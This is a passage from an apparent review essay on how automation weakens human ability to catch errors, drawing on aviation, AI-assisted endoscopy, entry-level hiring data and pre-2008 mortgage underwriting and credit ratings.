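*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarizes the longer record from aviation. A 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. This is bad for oversight, because a pilot has to notice and understand a problem before manual control can help. In a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. This suggests that long experience doesn't replace recent practice, although the practice wasn't randomly assigned, so pilots who flew more by hand may have differed in other ways.

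In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, the Inspector General of the US transport department found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who monitor automation stay proficient at manual flight, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. The agency therefore had no good way to tell whether airlines were maintaining the skill, and neither would a rival airline that hired their pilots.

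None of these studies isolates the cause of the weaker performance. Experiments can, but the best-known recent ones involve learners. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes two. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning a new software library. Those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided, though the outcome depended on how they used the AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students an AI tutor without safeguards. The students solved more problems while they had it, but once it was gone they scored below classmates who had never used it. Both experiments are about failing to acquire a skill, so they provide little evidence about whether an endoscopist with 27 years' experience can lose one.

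### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan ask how much skill an organization would choose to keep if it understood all this. Its staff and an automated checker both supply evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. The organization sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of good work, and then catches an error with probability

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

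where K is the skill of the staff, G is what the checker contributes, 0.25 is what untrained people would see anyway, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the checker fails, G drops to zero. Skill fades by 15% each period unless the organization pays for practice or training. It chooses how much to buy by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors, in the knowledge that the checker will be out of action a fifth of the time.

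| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with illustrative parameters, so only the pattern matters. It follows from the formula, in which raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 lifts detection from 53% to 87% with the weak checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strong one. The smaller gain hardly justifies the practice, so the organization lets the skill decline. When the strong checker fails after a long period of working well, the staff catch little more than untrained people would.

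In this example, the organization bears all the harm from missed errors, and nobody is careless. The organization is better off with the strong checker because over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weak checker, even though it misses more during failures (41.3% against 23.0%). As a stopgap, it can tolerate false alarms on 20% of good work during a failure, which raises the share of errors it catches at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

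The external cost appears when the organization bears only part of the harm. With the medium checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 and catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 2.46 and 50% for one that bears all of it. Making the organization pay for the other 70% would recover those 27 percentage points. It would not recover the drop from 75% to 50% that came with replacing the weak checker with the medium one, because even an organization that pays for all the harm accepts that drop. A regulator who wants better detection during failures than full liability produces has to require it directly. Gan and Gan calculate that holding the strong-checker organization to 50% would add about 15% to its costs.

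In the model, skill and software are substitutes. But some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, so a better tool could give the organization a reason to keep more skill. Gan and Gan recognize this possibility and propose introducing a checker to teams in random order, then testing each team without it.

### Training that arrives too late

An organization that finds its people have lost skill can promise to retrain them, but the training takes time to work. Suppose the organization needs a skill level of 1 to be safe during a failure, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no help from new training until four periods after the failure begins. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. The required starting level grows quickly with the delay,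 reaching 2.58 if training takes ten periods to help.

An employer can keep a smaller reserve of skilled people if trainees will soon be qualified, or if working without the checker restores the skill. It may need no reserve if the work can wait. A clinic can often postpone routine colonoscopies until somebody repairs the AI, but a crew in flight can't wait for a repair. An employer can also hire experienced people when the checker fails, which may be cheaper than keeping a reserve. But if the same checker fails for many employers at once, they will all be trying to hire the same few people.

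### Who bears the loss

When a doctor misses an adenoma, the patient is the first to be harmed. The clinic may never learn of it, because a cancer can take years to appear, and by then it would be very hard to prove that the doctor missed the adenoma by relying on AI. Any harm the clinic doesn't pay for is an external cost. A public insurer that pays for both colonoscopies and cancer treatment bears some of that cost, so it has a reason to act.

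If the clinic bears the cost of a drop in unaided detection through complaints, lawsuits or lost contracts, the drop is just a sign of a badly run service. The clinic chose the tool, employs the doctors and can measure the problem cheaply. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it off.

The harm is more clearly external when it falls on a later employer. If a doctor moves from a hospital with AI to one without it, the second hospital could get a less careful endoscopist than it expected. The closest evidence comes from the third phase of the Norwegian study, in which doctors had given up AI and showed no significant loss. So the external harm is unproven, and may be small, when established doctors change jobs. It is more likely when a doctor splits the week between two hospitals and only one has the tool,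 which resembles the Polish arrangement. The hospital without AI would then bear the whole drop in detection, while the other hospital benefited from the AI.

Whether employers neglect skills that their staff can take elsewhere depends partly on how much the staff value building them. In the model by Singh and colleagues, two firms decide how much of the work to leave to AI, and workers may choose the job that builds more skill. If workers care little about building skill, the firms involve them less than a firm that could retain them would. If workers care a lot, the firms may compete for them by offering practice, and underinvestment need not occur. One firm may also invest in skill while the other draws on the shared pool. Pilots and endoscopists could insist on practice more easily if employers published how much of it they offered.

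Airlines have stronger reasons than clinics to keep their staff in practice, because a crash is immediate, public and ruinously expensive. But crashes are rare, so an airline can neglect manual flying for years without seeing any harm. Some regulators therefore require a minimum amount of recent practice.

Hospitals decide whether to buy AI partly based on trials that compare it with unaided doctors. If the doctors in the comparison group have already lost skill by using AI elsewhere, every hospital that relies on the trial will overestimate the tool's benefit without noticing. Good data on unaided performance are a public good in the strict sense, and they become harder to collect as more clinics adopt AI.

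## Entry-level hiring and the supply of future experts

A profession can run short of experts even if its current members keep their skills, because those who retire need trained successors. Whether automation threatens the supply of successors depends on who pays to train them, a question economists debated long before AI.

### Who pays for training

In 1962 Gary Becker argued, as Singh and colleagues summarize him, that workers pay for training they can take to any employer. Suppose a trainee engineer does $40,000 worth of work in her first year, and teaching her takes $15,000 worth of a senior colleague's time. Afterwards she is worth $70,000 a year to any engineering office. Her employer can't recover the $15,000 later by paying her less than $70,000, because a rival would hire her away. So it pays her $25,000 in the first year to break even, which is $15,000 less than her work is worth.

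Lovett cites Becker for the claim that firms underinvest in portable skills because the people they train can leave for a competitor. But in Becker's account, trainees pay for the training that firms don't. They earn the higher wages that follow, so they have good reason to buy any training that is worth its cost to them. The only benefit they ignore is the public's benefit from having more people who can catch errors.

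Many firms do pay for portable training. In the 1990s, Acemoglu and Pischke attributed this to labour market imperfections, chiefly that pay rises less with skill than output does. Lovett adds that rivals may not know how good a trained worker is, or that few of them may be competing to hire her. If training raises the engineer's output by $30,000 a year but her pay by only $18,000, her employer keeps $12,000 a year and recovers the $15,000 cost of training in 15 months. If she leaves after 12 months, it loses $3,000, and her next employer may gain the $12,000 a year without paying for the training. Firms that expect this will train fewer people than they would if staff stayed.

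### When the junior work disappears

In both explanations, trainees do useful work while they learn. Lovett argues that junior work trained experts as a by-product, an arrangement he calls "accidental alignment", and considers what happens when trainees can no longer do useful work. Because no employer deliberately funded this training, none will notice that it has stopped doing so.

Suppose software takes over most of the routine calculations in the example, and the value of the trainee's first year of work falls from $40,000 to $10,000. Teaching her still costs $15,000. Under Becker's bargain, she would now have to work the year without wages and pay the office $5,000. Few people could do that, and a bank is unlikely to lend her the money because it can't repossess a skill. She may therefore go untrained even though the training would repay its cost many times over.

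She could buy the training from a university instead. Lovett doubts that this would work, and cites a review in which vocational programmes helped people into their first jobs but had no measurable effect on their long-term earnings. The review is weak evidence about engineers or lawyers, because their degrees differ from vocational programmes. Lovett also expects licensing rules to slow the loss in medicine and engineering, because they require supervised practice. He thinks software engineering, financial analysis and legal research are the most vulnerable professions.

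### What lost apprenticeship might cost

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models economic growth when beginners can get training only in exchange for their labour. They do routine tasks for experts, watch how those experts work, and later become experts with the best skill they have seen or a better one they think of. When firms automate routine tasks, beginners work with fewer experts. Today's experts gain from the cheaper work, but the next generation starts out knowing less. Firms automate more than is good for society because they don't take that loss into account.

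Ide estimates the fall in annual growth, in percentage points, as

Δg = 100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

where g is growth without the automation (2% a year), a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on know-how, which he sets at 65%. Experts' skills differ by an amount θ (0.5), and people spend T years (20) as beginners and as many again as experts.

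If machines take over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. Ide combines this with a forecast that AI will raise productivity once, by 0.71%. The slower growth cancels that gain within 15 years, and by 2100 output is 2.7% lower than it would have been without AI. If machines take over 30% of these tasks, annual growth falls by 0.35 percentage points, which cancels a one-time gain of 7% within 20 years and leaves output in 2100 about 14% lower.

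Ide says that this is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast. It leaves out anything AI adds to innovation and assumes that AI replaces beginners without ever helping them. The larger figure also depends heavily on how much of growth comes from passing on know-how. If that share is half what Ide assumes, the formula gives 0.08 points instead of 0.35. Know-how in the model raises output in general, so the result doesn't measure how many more errors would go uncaught.

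In a later version of the model, each beginner works for a single expert, and automation does harm even if every beginner still finds a job. The best experts' teaching is worth more than a beginner's labour. Since these experts can't charge beginners the difference, they give too little weight to beginners' learning when deciding whether to install a machine. The beginners they no longer hire go to weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to teach.

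The same version also shows how automation could help. If machines save experts enough time, each expert can run more projects and may take on more beginners in total. Automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm training. New technology can also create junior work. Spreadsheets, for example, replaced clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to clean and formulas to audit. The outcome in the model depends on whether beginners end up working with better or worse experts, and Ide acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the juniors displaced by AI go.

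### Workers who choose jobs for what they learn

The best theoretical reply to the commons claim is a model by Singh and colleagues in which firms may compete for workers by offering them practice. Firms have a reason to do this because pay for similar jobs is often standardized.

In the last period of the two-period model, a firm whose staff can't leave gives no practice to anybody who is worse at the task than the AI, because practice would lower output and the firm has no later period in which to use the skill. Two firms competing for the same staff may offer practice even then, because it attracts workers. They are more likely to do so when people learn quickly and when each worker brings in a large profit, and less likely when people choose jobs mainly for other reasons, such as a short commute.

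Singh and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that when workers care little about what a job teaches, mobility never raises investment in skill and usually lowers it. Their evidence that mobility can raise investment before the last period comes from numerical examples. In another example, a firm that gives its workers full practice earns 7.47 per worker, while an identical rival that gives none earns 7.73 because it later uses skills that the first firm paid for.

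Even where the reply holds, beginners may not benefit. A firm whose staff can't leave gives the most practice to its least skilled people, since turning them into an adequate backup for the AI costs the firm least. Competition for staff shifts practice towards people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because they sacrifice less output while they practise and a little more skill is worth more to them. The model also assumes that every worker is profitable to employ, so it can't be used to determine whether firms will stop hiring beginners at all, which is Lovett's main worry.

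Some evidence suggests that young people choose jobs for what they will learn. Ide notes that McKinsey accepts 0.6% of applicants and that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 hours a week or more. He interprets both partly as signs of how much young people value access to top practitioners, though prestige could also explain much of this. Ide also cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of office closures and reopenings at a Fortune 500 company. It found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. They were also more likely to be hired away, so other employers got part of the benefit of what they had learned.

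### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appear in the records throughout, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so AI has not caused widespread job losses in this sample.

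Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of about 19% in the exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. This is roughly the pattern to expect if employers were relying on existing experts and developing fewer new ones.

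An earlier edition of the study reported a 16% relative decline up to September 2025. That estimate adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, so it is not directly comparable with the 19% figure. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, with no similar decline where they mostly use it to help with their own work. That pattern fits Lovett's account well, though it doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

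Remote work is a rival explanation, since beginners may be harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of working from home. The table gives the change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, after allowing for various differences between occupations.

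| Difference allowed for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

On this measure, remote work explains little of the decline, but adjusting for the share of graduates shrinks it by half or more. With all three adjustments, the decline is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate hiring. Alternatively, AI may be good at exactly what graduates learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. There is a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

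They call their results descriptive and list other reasons for caution. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. The sample also includes only firms present throughout the period, so it leaves out start-ups, which might be hiring the young people that older firms no longer hire.

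Other studies compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Ide cites one by Hosseini and Lichtinger, in which adopters cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. This comparison is closer to the decision Lovett describes, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways that also affect hiring.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no such disruption. According to Ide, chatbots spread widely and people reorganized their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings. Lovett reports that recorded hours didn't change either in the first two years, and accepts that depletion is therefore not universal. The Danish result conflicts with the American one less than it seems to, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted through employment rather than base pay, and the earnings and hours of people in work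 are weak evidence about people who weren't hired. Still, the Danish result is a good reason not to assume that what happened at ADP's clients is happening everywhere.

### Whether the juniors who are hired still learn

A payroll record shows that a firm hired a 23-year-old analyst, but not whether she can tell a sound valuation from a plausible but wrong one. Lovett fears that beginners who work with AI will produce good work early without the struggle that teaches people to judge it. Employment could then look healthy even as the profession became worse at catching errors. Conversely, if AI took over only the work that taught beginners nothing, a firm could hire fewer of them and train each one better.

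The 19% gap isn't a count of lost training places either, because the exposed occupations include customer service, where few recruits would have become scarce experts.

Even a real loss of training places would take a long time to reduce the number of senior people. Suppose a profession takes in 19% fewer beginners every year from 2023, people become senior after ten years, and they retire after forty. The number of senior people doesn't change until 2033. By 2043, ten of the thirty senior year-groups are smaller, and the total is down by about 6%. It isn't down by the full 19% until 2063. If firms hired the missing people later, at 28 instead of 23, the loss would be smaller. There would be no shortage if software reduced the need for senior people faster than their number fell, though the growth in experienced employment suggests this hasn't happened yet.

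Direct tests of judgment could give an earlier warning. Lovett suggests showing AI output that contains a plausible mistake to people with different amounts of experience, and recording how many find it. Repeating the test as new groups reach the same level of experience would show whether they are learning less than their predecessors. The test would also have to record what people do about the mistake. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute that Lovett describes, 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI system's recommendations but kept following its advice.

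## Mortgage screening and credit ratings before 2008

Mortgage underwriters, who decide whether a borrower is an acceptable risk, once learned their trade much as Lovett describes, by working beside people who already knew it. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, quote the developers of an early computer system, who thought judging a loan file well took years of experience. During the 1990s, statistical software took over much of that judgment. Lenders kept most of the savings they didn't pass on to borrowers. When defaults soared after 2006, much of the loss fell on investors and taxpayers, who had no say in how lenders checked borrowers.

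Lenders were also selling more of their riskiest loans, and the buyers relied on credit ratings that the sellers paid for. Either change could have weakened the checks on bad loans even if every underwriter had kept her job, so the sequence of events alone doesn't establish that the software was to blame.

### From the underwriter to the score

Before 1990, underwriters applied "knock-out" rules, such as limits on the loan relative to the value of the house and on monthly payments relative to income. An application that met every limit was easy to approve. In marginal cases, the underwriter had to decide whether, say, a large down payment made up for a low income. Some lenders tried to program this reasoning into computers in the early 1990s, but found that underwriters relied largely on intuition rather than fixed steps.

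Other firms ignored the underwriters' reasoning and collected records of past loans to see which features predicted default. Defaults are rare, so one underwriter sees too few of them to learn how much each feature matters. Foote and colleagues report that the models predicted default much better once they included credit scores such as FICO, which summarizes a person's borrowing history in a number that usually falls between 500 and 800. The ratio of monthly payments to income, which underwriters had taken seriously, added little.

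Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders, spread the new method. Freddie Mac introduced its Loan Prospector software in 1995, and Fannie Mae soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002 lenders used these or similar systems for about two-thirds of American home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). The software cut the time for a decision from days or weeks to minutes. Fannie Mae estimated that it also saved as much as $1,500 a loan, according to Gates, Waldron and Zorn's *Automated Underwriting* (2003).

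The software used what economists call hard information, which a lender can record and a third party can verify. Soft information is what an underwriter learns but can't easily prove. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the examples of a borrower's job security and upcoming large expenses. An underwriter may also suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A FICO score includes none of this, nor the borrower's income. A lender that runs the software can still telephone the borrower's employer, but whether it does depends on what it stands to gain from the answer.

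### How well underwriters judged

The best evidence in favour of automation is a 2002 comparison of software and human underwriters by Freddie Mac researchers Gates, Perry and Zorn. It used about 1,000 loans that a major lender made in 1993 and 1994 and sold to Freddie Mac under an affordable housing programme. Underwriters had rated each loan "accept" or "caution" at the time. The researchers then ran the same loans through the software, Loan Prospector, and recorded which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by mid-2001.

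| Software's rating (1995 version) | Underwriter's rating | Share of loans | Delinquency rate, average = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

When the underwriters and the software disagreed, the software was right far more often. Overall, loans the underwriters accepted became delinquent at 1.03 times the average rate and loans they flagged at 0.96 times, so their ratings in this sample were no better than chance. Loans the software accepted became delinquent at 0.21 times the average rate, and loans it flagged at 1.63 times.

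Freddie Mac was testing its own product on a small sample from one lender. The sample included only loans the lender had made, so it left out rejected applicants, whom underwriters may have judged much more accurately. Even so, the test is evidence against the view that automation replaced a reliable human check.

In the same data, the 1995 version of the software accepted 45% of these loans, while the improved 2000 version accepted 87%. The average delinquency rate of the accepted loans therefore rose from 0.21 to 0.70 times the sample's average. Gates and colleagues regard the higher approval rate as a benefit because it gave more people access to credit. The 1995 version would have approved about 52% of the low- and moderate-income households that applied in 2002, while the 2002 version approved 83%. Many of those borrowers presumably repaid. But a lender can use a more accurate model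 either to reduce its losses or to lend to more people at the same risk, and the model does not determine which.

### Borrowers who scored 619 and 621

Most lenders in the subprime market, which served borrowers with weak credit or little paperwork, sold their loans instead of keeping them. In this process, called securitization, the loans were pooled with thousands of others, and investors bought securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid. The share of subprime lending that was securitized rose from less than 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

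*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) tested whether selling loans made lenders careless. It used a mid-1990s rule of thumb from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which advised caution with borrowers whose credit scores were below 620. A borrower who scores 621 is hardly different from one who scores 619, but if investors preferred scores above 620, the lender could sell the first borrower's loan more easily and had less reason to screen her carefully.

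Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, focusing on low-documentation loans, whose borrowers had not proved their income. There were more than twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years. The gap was 10–25% of an average default rate of 5%, or roughly one extra default per 100 to 200 loans. Differences in loan terms or borrowers' recorded characteristics did not explain it. Loans with full documentation had a similar cutoff at 600, with twice as many loans just above it as just below, but no significant gap in defaults. That makes sense if lenders could learn from the documents most of what they would otherwise have had to ask.

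Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders screened differently above and below a credit score of 620 but deny that securitization was the reason. The main data in the original study contained only loans that lenders had sold, so they can show that the number of sold loans jumps at 620, but not that a loan with a score of 621 is more likely to be sold than one with a score of 619. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also include the loans lenders kept. In those records, the number of loans and the default rate both jump at 620, but the share sold does not.

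They argue that lenders adopted the cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines required it and underwriting software included it. Such a rule is sensible when a full review has a fixed cost. If a review costs $300 and is worth that only for applicants above a certain level of risk, a lender will review everyone below some score and no one above it. Defaults will then jump just above the cutoff, even if the lender keeps every loan.

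Keys and colleagues had tried to rule this out by studying laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which they said made loans harder to sell for a time. The gap in defaults shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned afterwards. But the laws also aimed to prevent defaults directly, and Georgia's, for instance, required counselling before some loans. Bubb and Kaufman also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

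### The reply about pooling

In their reply, Keys and his co-authors objected that Bubb and Kaufman had pooled two different markets, one for loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans bought by private investors. The share sold and the default rate both jumped at 620 only among low-documentation loans in the private market, and mixing these loans with the rest hid the jump in sales. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, add that the time a loan takes to sell affected how lenders screened, because a lender that must hold a loan for longer is more exposed to an early default.

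Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answer that the two markets were not separate. Of the loans in their sample that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, 18% had belonged to one of those companies at one time and to a private pool at another. Loans too large for the two companies to buy also show the default gap, but no jump in sales. Lenders were still using the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed.

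The size of the effect is another problem for the original theory. Keys and his co-authors estimated that, at one lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base above 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12%. It seems unlikely that such a small increase in the chance of selling a loan nearly doubled defaults.

The dispute is unresolved, and both sides have published in peer-reviewed journals. Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the cutoff seems stronger, since the rule predates the large private market and outlasted it. Selling loans could still have made lenders careless, because if it made them equally careless with all borrowers, there would be no jump at 620.

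Both sides agree that lenders looked harder at applicants below 620 and that those loans defaulted less often than loans just above 620. This matters more for oversight capacity than their disagreement does. Closer review was therefore still catching bad loans that would have passed on score alone. If a default costs $60,000, preventing one default in every 100 to 200 loans saves $300 to $600 a loan. That is less than the $1,500 that Fannie Mae said automation could save, but a lender could have kept much of that saving by automating the easy cases and reviewing only the doubtful ones.

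### Why the default models stopped working

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, avoid the dispute about the 620 credit score cutoff by looking at how lending changed over time. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, ten of them will default, and each default loses $40,000. Interviewing all 100 costs $50,000, at $500 each, and identifies six of the ten, which prevents $240,000 in losses. A lender that sells 30% of its loans bears 70% of those losses, so the interviews save it $168,000 and it keeps doing them. If it sells 85%, they save it only $36,000, which is less than they cost, so it stops.

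A model fitted to the earlier loans would have predicted that about 4% of borrowers with this score default, because lenders had turned away six of the ten who would have defaulted. Once the interviews stop, the rate is 10%, because those riskier borrowers now get loans too. The score still measures the same thing, but part of the model's accuracy had depended on loan officers' interviews, which the data did not record. This is an example of what economists call the Lucas critique, that a pattern in old data stops holding once people's incentives change.

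Investors who understood this would pay less for the loans, as they do in the theoretical model of Rajan and colleagues. The lender then bears the cost of its own carelessness, but still has no reason to interview borrowers, because it can't prove to investors that it did. Investors who rely on old default rates pay too much and bear the loss themselves.

The data fit this account fairly well. In 1997 credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on subprime loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much other information. A default model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, and the error grew as securitization increased. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, the people a loan officer would have learned most about by asking questions.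 As a check, the researchers fitted a model to the earliest loans, and its average error was about zero in predicting defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still sold relatively few of their loans.

Falling house prices also raised defaults. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for them and kept refitting the model to recent loans, about half the prediction error remained. That half can't all be attributed to missing interviews. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, for example, blame lenders' heavy reliance on mortgage brokers, whom big lenders used to expand quickly. Brokers could have made loans worse even if lenders' own staff screened them the same way as before.

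### Whether the technology drove the boom

If software had caused the credit boom by loosening standards, borrowers who had failed the old tests should have gained the most. Foote and colleagues find this pattern in the 1990s. Mortgages grew faster at the lower end of the income distribution than at the top, because the software gave little weight to the ratio of mortgage payments to income. Home ownership rose especially among young graduates, whose incomes were low but likely to grow.

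In the 2000s, by contrast, the average new mortgage grew at about the same rate for rich and poor borrowers. Foote and colleagues conclude that lenders and borrowers at all incomes expected house prices to keep rising, and that this optimism drove the boom. In an earlier version of their paper, they concede that automated underwriting may have let the boom grow by making it easier for people to act on that optimism.

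This is good evidence against the idea that software caused the boom by making it easier for poor people to borrow, but weaker evidence about the quality of screening. A lender that stopped asking whether a borrower's job was secure could still lend the same average amount at each income level, but to people less likely to repay.

### Investors who relied on ratings

Most investors in mortgage securities relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch instead of examining the loans themselves. Regulation encouraged this. Under American bank rules from 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities with one of the top two ratings. Money market funds had to buy highly rated debt, and many pension funds' own rules barred anything below investment grade. A high rating was therefore valuable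 to a buyer even if it gave little information about the loans.

The raters relied on much the same hard information as the lenders. Their models used credit scores and loan terms, and the raters generally did not check loan files. According to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, one Moody's model tested loans against 1,250 simulated economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. The model gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall in prices. Moody's had no model for the combined risks of subprime loans until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

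A nationwide fall in house prices mattered so much because ratings depended on how many loans would default together. Banks divided each pool of mortgages into slices, and the senior slice lost money only after the others had absorbed their losses. They then bundled lower slices from many pools into new securities, and much of that debt also received the top rating.

Suppose a security is built from ten bonds, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its senior slice loses money only if at least four fail. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of that is 1.3%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that house prices fall everywhere. Each bond has a 40% chance of failing if they do and a 2.5% chance if they don't. Each bond's overall chance of failing is still 10%, but the senior slice now has a 12.4% chance of losing money. A rater who is right about every bond but treats the failures as unrelated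 can therefore understate the risk of the senior slice almost tenfold.

According to the Commission, Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Standard & Poor's changed its default model in November 2007, and the change raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, according to Rajan and colleagues.

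### Who paid the raters

Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. A published rating is close to a public good because one subscriber can easily share it with others, and this is a common explanation for why the agencies began charging issuers instead. The change solved the free-rider problem but gave the agencies a reason to please issuers. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a planned security and hire the most generous. The Commission lists flawed models, pressure from paying clients and the pursuit of market share among the causes of Moody's failures.

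The two causes are hard to separate because people choose a model's assumptions. An analyst who assumed a nationwide fall in house prices would have lost her employer business. But raters paid by investors might also have failed to predict one, because the available data contained few precedents. The conflict of interest probably did the most harm after doubts had arisen, when a rater could have tightened its assumptions but would have lost deals.

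People did review loans, but the Commission's account shows why their ability to catch errors was not enough. Clayton Holdings checked samples of loans for the banks that bought and pooled them. From January 2006 to June 2007 it examined about 911,000 loans and found that 28% neither met the lender's standards nor had features that made up for falling short. The banks accepted 39% of those anyway. They could use the findings to bargain for a lower price on the rest of a pool. Clayton's reports were private property, and investors generally did not learn of the findings.

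### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators now require a bank to judge for itself whether a borrower can meet its commitments. Many banks calculate the capital they must hold against securitized loans with a formula that includes how many of the underlying loans are in arrears. In 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission removed ratings from its rule on what money market funds may buy.

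The law did not ban the use of ratings, and banks may still consult them. It does not cover insurance, which the states regulate. In 2025 the states' common rules still used ratings to set the capital that insurers must hold against most of their bonds. From January 2026, analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners can challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. Private investment mandates, bond indexes and international capital standards for banks also still use ratings.

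Removing a rating from a rule does not create an independent check. A small bank without analysts may still consult the same three agencies, or apply the regulator's formula, which every other bank also applies. Issuers still pay for most ratings, a conflict of interest that the formula avoids. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a third party would assign raters to securities, but the Commission has not introduced one.

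Bubb and Kaufman note that the Act also required those who securitize mortgages to keep 5% of the risk, though regulators later exempted loans that meet certain standards. In the interview example, a lender that keeps 5% would save only $12,000 by spending $50,000 on interviews, so that stake would not lead it to resume them. The Act's requirement that lenders verify a borrower's ability to repay may well do more, given that Keys and colleagues found no default gap among fully documented loans.

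### How much to blame on automated judgment

No study divides the losses among automated judgment, the sale of loans and the way raters were paid. The three causes also reinforced one another, so assigning each a percentage of the total would be misleading. But some comparisons help show how much of the loss automation could have caused.

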